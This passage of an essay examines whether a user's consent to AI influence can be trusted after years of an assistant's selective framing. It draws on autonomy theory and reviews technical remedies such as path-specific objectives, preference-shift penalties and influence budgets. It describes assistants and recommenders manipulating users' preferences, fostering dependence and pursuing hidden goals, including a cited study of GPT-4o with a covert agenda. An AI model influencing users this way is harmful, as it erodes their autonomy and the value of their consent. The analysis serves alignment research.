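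In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that higher-order desires are still only desires. Including them in a conflict adds more competing desires without explaining why any of them should represent the person. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as Frankfurt's second addict is to his cravings. If a decisive commitment just means refusing to go any higher, Watson thinks, the stopping point is arbitrary after all. If the commitment is instead what makes a desire represent the person, the hierarchy of desires is not what matters.

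Watson distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims he would say make for a good and defensible life if he were calm and not deceiving himself. A person can reject some of his values only by relying on others, because if he rejected them all he would have no point of view left. This gives the upward series a place to stop. Mitchell-Yellin's *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014) defends Watson's account against a more recent charge that theories of this kind lead to a vicious regress.

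Neither answer helps much when an AI has influenced a person for years. Watson's calm moment would expose a view a person holds only when upset, but a view she has slowly absorbed will still be there when she is calm. Frankfurt later put less weight on decisive commitments and more on satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain as the absence of restlessness or resistance. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes the same condition as having no higher-order aversion to the desire. An assistant that was very effective at influencing its user would leave her feeling no resistance, so she would meet this condition because the influence had worked.

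### Judging a value by its history

The natural remedy is to ask how the person came to approve of the desire. Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates replies to the regress, such as Frankfurt's, that are based on the structure of a person's desires from those based on the process that produced them. Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele all take the second approach.

In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin argued that people are autonomous only if they identify with what motivates them, and if the way they came to identify with it meets certain conditions, a requirement he called procedural independence. In the *Epilogue* to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he contrasted hypnosis and deception with true information and rational inquiry. When a person has been hypnotised or deceived, we regard somebody else as responsible for her reasoning and conclusions.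 Dworkin admitted that he had not worked out the criteria for telling the two kinds of influence apart, and thought this was perhaps the most crucial remaining task.

The case of the AI assistant shows why the criteria are needed. For a year, the assistant chose which truths about closeness and independence to mention to the woman, so her new view may not be her own, even though everything she heard was true. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

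There is also a danger of arguing in a circle. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) that it is very hard to say which kinds of reasoning undermine autonomy without relying on the idea of autonomy itself. If a company promised to avoid any influence that "stops users thinking for themselves", somebody would still have to decide which influences do that.

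Christman offered a more definite test in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to this:

1. The person did not resist the way her desire developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

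The test is only whether a person would have objected to how her values developed. It doesn't require an endless series of approvals, or that she created her own values.

Mele noticed that the rationality requirement applied only to a person's reflection while the desire was developing. Christman told him in correspondence that he also wanted the person to be minimally rational in the present, and Mele called this a step in a promising direction. The added requirement matters for long-term use of an AI because someone may have thought carefully about a change in her first year of use and be unable to reconsider it in her sixth.

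In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) extended the account from desires to values and character traits, and admitted two remaining problems. First, asking what someone would have done is notoriously unreliable, because irrelevant accidents could affect the answer. Second, people can feel differently about a trait and about how they got it. He says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods.

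Mele's best-known case, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in living by these values but Beth is not. If he is right, no test that looks only at a person's present state of mind can establish that she is autonomous.

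The woman's case falls somewhere between the two. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's judgement overnight, whereas the assistant has talked to its user for years, and she could have disagreed at any point. That makes her new values more her own than Beth's are. But Ann's values presumably came from many teachers, books and friends, and none of them was present every evening and remembered every conversation.

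### After six years of advice

Suppose the woman has used the assistant for six years. It has never broken a rule or told her anything false, but it has mentioned the costs of keeping people at a distance far more often than the benefits. One calm morning she opens the settings and asks to lift the ban on using her loneliness. When the waiting period ends, she still wants the change and feels no unease about it. She meets Frankfurt's condition and probably Watson's too. The assistant's influence would also pass the final-state test that Kanwal and Tran propose, since she would look back on the six years with approval.

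The service could hold her to the consent she gave before she first used the assistant. This is the simplest answer to the backward part of the regress, because the assistant had not yet said anything to her. But she also knew least about it then, and the company had written the questions. If the first permission always prevailed, she could never revise it in light of experience, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about. Some users will also have no consent that predates AI influence. A teenager may have talked to AI systems since early childhood, and someone who switches assistants brings along whatever the last one taught her. The first consent is more useful as a record to compare with later requests. If today's request contradicts it, somebody should look at what happened in between.

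To apply Christman's test, the service could show her how often the assistant had raised each side and ask whether she would have resisted if she had noticed. But by then she already thinks better of being influenced, and she may look at the slanted record and say that she needed to hear it. Asking her to imagine ideal conditions for reflection doesn't solve this problem either. Franklin and colleagues observe that the usual conditions, such as full information, no pressure and plenty of time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments instead. If the assistant has persuaded her of this, it has changed her idea of good reflection.

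She could reduce this problem by saying on the first day what she would object to later. "I would mind if it kept raising one side of a personal question" is specific enough for someone else to check against the record. She won't think of everything, but her answer won't depend on how she feels six years later. An outsider could also assess Christman's second condition without relying on her opinion, for example by checking whether the assistant discouraged her from asking anyone else.

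Another reply is to have her consult somebody else before the change takes effect. A friend who knew her before she had the assistant may remember why she made the rule. A second AI could read the record without having spent six years in the conversation. But this adviser will influence her too, and if all influence needed prior consent, the regress would start again. The regress stops being a serious problem if the adviser only has to be independent, with different blind spots and no stake in her answer.

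How independent the advisers are matters more than how many there are. If two advisers each miss a slanted process 20% of the time, both will miss it in 4% of cases when their mistakes are unrelated, but in 20% when they make the same mistakes, so the second adviser adds nothing. A second model from the same company, trained on similar data, might well share many of the first model's mistakes, and so might a friend who talks to the same assistant every night.

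An adviser can also do harm. Buss and Westlund describe accounts of autonomy on which people need some self-respect and self-trust to have a point of view of their own. A second AI that kept telling the woman her judgement was compromised could weaken the autonomy it was supposed to protect. It would do better to ask her for the best case for her old rule and then leave the decision to her.

Protections that nobody can waive don't depend on the user's consent, but they may not settle the case of a lonely woman who accepts affectionate persuasion. The legal ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and she may not suffer any. These protections also depend on voters and legislators, who use AI assistants too, so the question of whether AI shaped their support for the law could also arise. That support is harder for one assistant to shape, because a law needs the agreement of many people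 who hear from different sources, though this would be less true if most of them relied on the same few models.

The most far-reaching reply rejects step 4 of the regress. Everybody's values come partly from other people, and we don't usually think this makes their decisions worthless. Andrews Reath argues in *Autonomy, ethical* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that if autonomy meant creating one's values from nothing, nobody would have it. People need only the capacity to assess their values critically and to change them if they see reason to. Dworkin himself moved in this direction. According to *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), he dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, and instead required the capacity to ask whether they do.

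This reply is right about influence in general. The woman's consent is not void just because the assistant once told her something that changed her mind. But Reath also says that outside manipulation can interfere with the capacity for reflection, and that a full account has to specify which influences undermine it. So the company still has to show that its assistant has left this capacity intact.

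Three questions can help check for this. Can she explain why she once wanted the ban, in terms her earlier self would have accepted? Has she recently disagreed with the assistant about something that mattered, and acted on her own view? Does she still discuss personal decisions with people who might object? If all three answers are yes, it seems she could still have made the decision herself despite six years of influence. Someone who has left her moral judgements to an AI for years, as a few users studied by Sharma and colleagues seemed ready to do, may be out of practice at the reflection this reply depends on.

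### Worthless, or not enough

The regress could support either of two conclusions. One is that consent to AI influence is worthless. This follows only if any unpermitted influence on a decision cancels that decision, which is the strictest form of step 4, and if the AI has influenced every permission back to the first. The strict form of step 4 is too strong. It would cancel a patient's consent to an operation because her surgeon had explained why she needed it, and a marriage because the couple had changed each other's minds about marrying. The second condition is false for anyone who wrote her rules before she used an AI.

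The other conclusion is that consent alone is not enough. This requires only that an AI can sometimes shape a person's consent in ways she would have objected to, and that her saying yes doesn't reveal when this has happened. The second point seems secure, since the woman would sound equally sincere whether the assistant had helped her understand something or worn her down. The first is likely, given how easily wording and timing affect people's choices, though nobody has shown how far an AI can shift someone's meta-preferences over several years.

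If consent isn't enough, the service needs evidence independent of the consent. This could include how the assistant raised the subject, whether it gave both sides, what the user wrote at the start, and who gains if she agrees. The service should ask for more evidence when more is at stake. A user who wants blunter comments on her cooking can have them at once. The check should be much closer if she has talked to a companion app for years, wants to let it appeal to her loneliness, and its maker earns more if she stays. That check would be easier to pass if the assistant's training had given it no reason to seek her agreement.

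The woman's request could then go through in stages. The service would show her the original rule, her reasons for it, and a record of what the assistant had said about closeness since. She would talk to a friend who doesn't use the assistant. If she still wanted the change, the ban would lift for a month and then return automatically, and the assistant would not be allowed to ask her to renew the permission. She might conclude that she was right to want the ban gone, but she would do so while it was back in force and the assistant could no longer use her loneliness to persuade her.

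## Technical ways to keep an AI from shaping consent

An assistant is less likely to talk the woman out of her ban if it gains nothing when she lifts it. Waiting periods and second opinions apply only after she has asked for a change. Engineers can act earlier by changing the objective they train the AI to maximise. They want to remove influence incentives, features of an objective that make changing the person part of the best way to score well. Most of this research concerns recommender systems, but an assistant that scores better when its users loosen their rules has the same problem.

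### Influence compared with inaction

Nobody can say how far an AI has influenced someone without some idea of what she would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use their inaction policy, π_noop, for comparison. Under inaction, each possible sequence of a person's cognitive states, ξ^θ, has some probability. A policy π influences her if it changes any of those probabilities:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

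An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences her in this sense.

Suppose the woman has a 10% chance of coming to think her ban unnecessary within a year if the assistant does nothing, and a 40% chance if it talks to her every night. By this definition, the nightly talks influence her, even if the assistant never mentions the ban. They would also influence her if they lowered the chance to 2%. The definition covers both helpful and harmful influence, whatever anyone intended.

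Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined a narrower kind of incentive. They draw diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. In one example, a recommender chooses which posts to show, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often she clicks. The recommender may have an incentive to control her opinions because a chain of arrows leads from its choice, through her opinions, to the clicks it is scored on. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) says more plainly that the system needs both the ability to change her opinions and a motive to do so.

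Engineers can do little about a recommender's ability to influence people, since whatever it shows them will affect them. But *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that engineers can choose an objective in which changes in a user's opinions don't affect the system's score. Most of the remedies below do this.

### Short and long planning horizons

It might seem simpler to limit the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its score. Suppose the woman rates a week with the assistant at 6 points while her ban is in force, and would rate it at 7 without the ban. To persuade her to lift it, the assistant would have to drop hints for four weeks, which she would find tiresome and rate at 2 points each.

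| Planning horizon | Total if it leaves the ban alone | Total if it drops hints |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 72 | 64 |
| 20 weeks | 120 | 120 |
| 52 weeks | 312 | 344 |

A system that plans 12 weeks ahead does better to leave the ban alone, while one that plans a year ahead does better to remove it. This illustrates a theorem by Carroll and colleagues that, with a long enough horizon, a system does better by permanently changing a person into someone easier to satisfy. The theorem holds however unpleasant the change is, because a one-off loss becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough period. A short horizon also stops a system from learning slow methods. If changing someone's mind takes 20 conversations, a system that looks only ten ahead will never learn that doing so is worthwhile.

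But a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm its influence does. In another of their examples, a recommender can show a user clickbait, which she enjoys at first but which makes her lose trust in its recommendations. The recommender always chooses clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but avoids it if it looks further. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. An assistant trained on ratings of single replies could have the same flaw. If it offered to be more affectionate on a miserable evening, the woman might rate the offer highly, then regret a week later that she had accepted it.

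Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar weakness in a simulation. A recommender that planned far ahead drew users' preferences towards one spot, where they were easier to predict. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same, but less strongly. Shortening the planning horizon may therefore reduce influence without removing it, and also makes the system worse at tasks that need planning.

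### Scoring by preferences the system can't change

Everitt and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the same horizon but changes whose preferences count. Later papers describe it differently. Ashton and Franklin say the recommender serves the preferences a user would have had if she had never used it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a simpler method, in which engineers learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and use it to score everything the recommender shows her. Their description is probably more reliable, because two of the three worked on the original paper.

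Both versions remove the direct reward for changing her. If she prefers local news to celebrity gossip, turning her into a gossip fan wouldn't raise the recommender's score, which would still depend on her preference for local news. The two versions differ when her life changes. If she has a baby and wants to read about sleep, a frozen model would keep scoring articles by her old tastes, which is the lock-in problem again. The other version would account for the baby, but engineers would have to estimate what she would now like if she had never used the recommender, which nobody can observe.

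*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether freezing the model is enough. On one plausible reading of the causal diagram, the recommender still influences the user in a goal-directed way, because it would behave differently if its recommendations began to affect her differently. This might happen, for example, if the company built its model from the records of people influenced by earlier recommendations.

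Proxies are a more practical worry. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that removing an incentive to influence one thing does little if the system still has an incentive to influence a proxy for it. Suppose engineers stop the assistant from gaining when the woman changes her mind about being influenced, but still reward it for the hours she spends with it. If people who depend on an assistant spend more hours with it, training may teach it to make her dependent, which may change her views on influence anyway.

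### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the frozen model. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's preferences are a good example. Their method, a path-specific objective, rewards an action for its effects except those that work by changing the delicate part. In symbols, the score of an action a is

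U(π, Z_ā, a)

where π is the policy the system will follow afterwards, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have been in after the default action. Engineers calculate what a would achieve if her preferences had developed as they would have under ā.

They illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if he were still on the path. Pushing him then gains nothing, so it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, though, it will take the short way.

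The same would apply to the woman's ban if engineers treated it as delicate. The assistant would gain nothing by persuading her to lift it. If she lifted it for her own reasons, the assistant could be as affectionate as she now allowed. But it would also make use of the change if its own careless remarks had caused it. In the ice-cream example, when Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the man into the river by accident and then took the short way.

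Engineers can choose the default in three ways. They can simulate how a user's preferences would develop under a policy they trust, apply a rule about how such preferences usually drift, or hold the preferences where they are, which amounts to the frozen model. Simulating a trusted policy is the most principled choice but requires the best simulation.

All three versions remove the incentive to change her but don't prevent accidental change, so the method is safe only if her preferences are stable, meaning that side effects rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when somebody presses the right spots but stays shut under careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Stability seems less likely for a woman who lives alone and talks to one assistant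 most evenings. The most comforting reply on a bad night may also make her rely more on the assistant, and an assistant that was only trying to comfort her would choose that reply.

Their own simulation built on earlier work by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, and had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Periodically, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favored recommenders that made their users more predictable. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. An accurate recommender causes more drift because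 it shows people the same topics repeatedly.

The researchers allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty, on the assumption that building loyalty through good service is acceptable. This is reasonable for news articles, but with a companion app, loyalty may be the dependence that the user wanted to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

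The method would also be hard to use on real people, because engineers would need an accurate causal diagram of how an assistant affects someone and a way to observe at least part of her state of mind. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't separate the influence that runs through her preferences from the rest. In a simulation, engineers can build in the assumptions that make the calculation possible.

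### Penalising the shift

Because a system can change people without any incentive to do so, Carroll and colleagues (2022) also penalise the change itself. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose to estimate each user's preferences and how they develop. Engineers then use the network to simulate how people would change under a new recommender before its release.

The researchers compare the predicted change in a user's preferences with two references: her preferences at the start, and those she would develop if the recommender showed her items at random. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would compare her with a version of herself who could take in everything available and choose freely, but that data can't be collected. The training objective adds up how well each item suits her current preferences, her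 original ones and the ones she would have had with random recommendations. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs for recommenders with a long horizon.

| How well the chosen items suited | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
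| Her preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender changed users' preferences and then satisfied the new ones, giving people things they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, though few companies would accept it willingly.

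These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real ones. The researchers therefore also trained recommenders on the neural network's imitation of users. The penalty still worked, but the network underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised recommender, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The network still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so it could help a company choose between designs, but its estimates of how much a design changes people would be unreliable.

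Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning behind this method promising but the execution lacking, particularly its use of random recommendations to define natural change. The simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows that random items also shift preferences. The method is even harder to apply to an assistant. A video site can show random videos, but an assistant that gave random replies would be useless, and its users would not develop naturally by talking to it.

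### Natural-shifts and constrained objectives

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turn the idea of a natural course into two objectives for their own model. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the selves the person might have been at that point if the AI had done nothing, weighted by how likely each one was:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the woman would still want her ban in a year if the assistant did nothing. If she still wanted it, she would rate an appeal to her loneliness at −10, and if she didn't, she would rate it at 5. Weighted by these probabilities, the appeal scores 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7. The assistant should avoid it, even if months of conversation have already made her welcome such appeals.

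This avoids the worst of the lock-in problem, because a person's natural course can include changes of mind. But it can still reward bad influence if her natural self would approve. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. He keeps his ambition if the AI does nothing, so the objective rewards the AI for making him a poet. It fails on clickbait for a similar reason. It scores every item by the enthusiasm of a user who has never seen the clickbait and so still trusts the site. It also doesn't reward the AI for helping a person develop better values than she would have reached alone.

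The constrained objective rules out influence altogether. The AI maximises her satisfaction as she goes along, but only among policies that leave the probabilities of her future states exactly as inaction would:

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

This constraint removes influence by definition, but it also removes most of an assistant's usefulness. Since θ includes beliefs and moods, the assistant would break the constraint by cheering the woman up, or by telling her the average local rent if she didn't already know it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

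### Welcome and unwelcome change

Ashton and Franklin object that the cause of a change can't show whether the person wanted it, and their objection applies to all these methods. Two users might start watching the same cookery videos and both lose interest in fast food. A perfect causal diagram would be the same for both, even if one had wanted this for years and the other felt that someone had taken a pleasure from her.

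This is a good objection to using any of the methods alone, but a weaker one to using them to protect a permission scheme, because the person's own instructions can then supply what the causal analysis lacks. The woman could let the assistant try to make her keener on exercise, and engineers could reward it for succeeding. They would treat everything else she cares about as delicate, especially her views on how the assistant may influence her.

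If an assistant scores better whenever a user permits more influence over her values, its best policy may be to get her to permit more. A path-specific objective could remove this incentive by scoring the assistant as if her permissions had stayed as she first set them. This is much more practical than doing the same for her values, because her permissions are settings that the company can read. She could still change them, and the assistant would follow the new ones, but its training would never have rewarded it for causing the change.

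This would remove the assistant's most obvious reason to seek her agreement, but it wouldn't fully solve the regress of consent, since the assistant could still affect her wishes by accident or through a proxy such as time spent in the app. It would also fail if the company rewarded the assistant for looser permissions in other ways, for example by choosing its next model according to how many users subscribe.

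### An influence budget

A company could instead accept that its assistant will change people and limit how much. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget, a cap on how far an AI may move a person's preferences from a baseline. At each time t, they compare her expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a reference policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] )

Here E means the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

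Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is the budget for the whole period, and δ_max caps the gap at any one time.

Suppose a researcher could measure the woman's concern for tenants on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is 0.15 and the cap is 0.10. In one case, the assistant steadily moves her concern away from its baseline. In the other, it moves her concern by 0.05 in the first period and then stops, but the change lasts.

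| Period | Gradual change: gap | Running total | Single lasting change: gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The gradual change exceeds the budget in the fourth period, although no gap reaches the cap. The budget therefore catches slow drift that requests for consent to single items would miss. But the single change also uses 0.20 and exceeds the budget, even though the assistant has not influenced her since the first period, because the sum counts a lasting change again at every measurement. Weekly measurements would use up the budget about four times as fast as monthly ones, and any permanent change, however small, would eventually exceed it.

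The company could instead count only new movement. The gradual change would then use 0.08 and the single change 0.05, so both would pass. But this would miss an assistant that kept her away from her baseline by persuading her again whenever she began to drift back. To distinguish this from a change that lasts on its own, the company would have to know whether she would return to her baseline if the assistant stopped.

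Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. An assistant could move the woman by 0.09 overnight and stay under a cap of 0.10. Limiting speed would require comparing each gap with the one before.

Using expected values leaves another loophole. Suppose an assistant's approach has an even chance of raising her concern for tenants by 0.3 or lowering it by 0.3. On a single scale, her expected position doesn't move, so the gap is zero and the approach uses none of the budget. Yet she is certain to end up far from where she would have been. Averaging the distance over possible outcomes, instead of measuring the distance between averages, would catch this.

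### Who sets the budget

Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance, and say that each choice involves a moral judgement. The company is badly placed to make that judgement if it earns more from users who change. The user has the best claim to decide how much influence she wants, but a generous budget would let the assistant influence her next decision about it. A regulator avoids both problems but can't know what suits each person. Someone in therapy may want an amount of change that would alarm someone who uses an assistant to write emails.

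A regulator could perhaps set a maximum and let users choose anything below it. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a companion app with a long memory would need tighter limits than a search tool. A user could also set separate budgets for different preferences. The woman might allow large changes in her taste in music, moderate ones in her politics, and almost none in her willingness to be influenced.

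### Measuring a change of 0.02

None of the evidence for these remedies comes from real users. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives, including the version equivalent to a frozen model, only in simulation. The 2022 paper on penalties also used simulated users. Carroll and colleagues worked out their natural-shifts and constrained objectives on small invented examples, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments on influence budgets. Researchers write the program that determines a simulated user's preferences, so they can look those preferences up, which they can't do with real people.

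*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) suggests how difficult this would be. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as money, health and relationships. For some participants, the model had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as making them dependent on it, or beneficial, such as encouraging them to seek support from other people. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. On average, their beliefs moved about 10 points towards the model's goal when it was harmful, but hardly moved when it was beneficial.

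The researchers then asked language models to predict how far each person's belief had changed. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for at most a quarter of the variation. The models also consistently underestimated the size of the changes. The neural network in the 2022 simulation similarly underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised recommender. A company that used such predictions to enforce a budget would probably allow more influence than it intended.

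The study did not test any of the remedies, and it measured beliefs over one conversation, which should be easier than measuring values over a year. Even so, among people whose assistant had no hidden goal, the change in rating had a standard deviation of 22 points, or 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the whole budget in the example. Some of that variation was presumably real change and some was noise, but ratings like these could not detect a gap of 0.02 in one woman's concern for tenants.

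With that much variation, a company would need about 2,000 users of its assistant and 2,000 of a reference system to have a good chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02. Large companies have far more users than that, so they could find out whether an assistant changes people on average, and in which direction. They could then fix or withdraw it if the change was too great. But they still couldn't tell the woman whether it had exceeded her own budget.

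### A baseline when AI is everywhere

All of these methods except the frozen model need some account of how a person would have developed otherwise. Inaction is easy to define in a model but harder to define in a conversation. If the woman tells her assistant that she feels worthless and it doesn't reply, its silence will affect her too. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and say developers should be more cautious about influence in those cases.

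Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary. They suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one, since comparing it with no tutor would make a pupil who learned nothing the ideal. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction or violence. For the smoker who has failed to quit five times, that baseline is continued smoking, so any assistant that helped him stop would use up its budget.

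The problem gets worse as more people use AI. If the woman gave up her assistant, she would probably switch to a rival. Suppose either assistant would lower her concern for tenants from 0.8 to 0.6 over several years. Her own assistant then has no influence compared with the rival, but it lowers her concern by 0.2 compared with life without AI. The second comparison seems more relevant, but it may become impossible to make, because people who avoid AI will be unusual in other ways and will still have friends, newspapers and employers who use it.

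Her answers from before she first used an assistant would be a useful reference if anyone had recorded them. Comparing them with her later answers couldn't separate the assistant's effect from the effect of growing older or becoming a landlord. But if thousands of people's records showed the same drift whichever assistant they used, the cause would more likely be something the assistants had in common. Each company could then truthfully report that its product had stayed within budget compared with the others, so someone outside the companies would have to keep the records.
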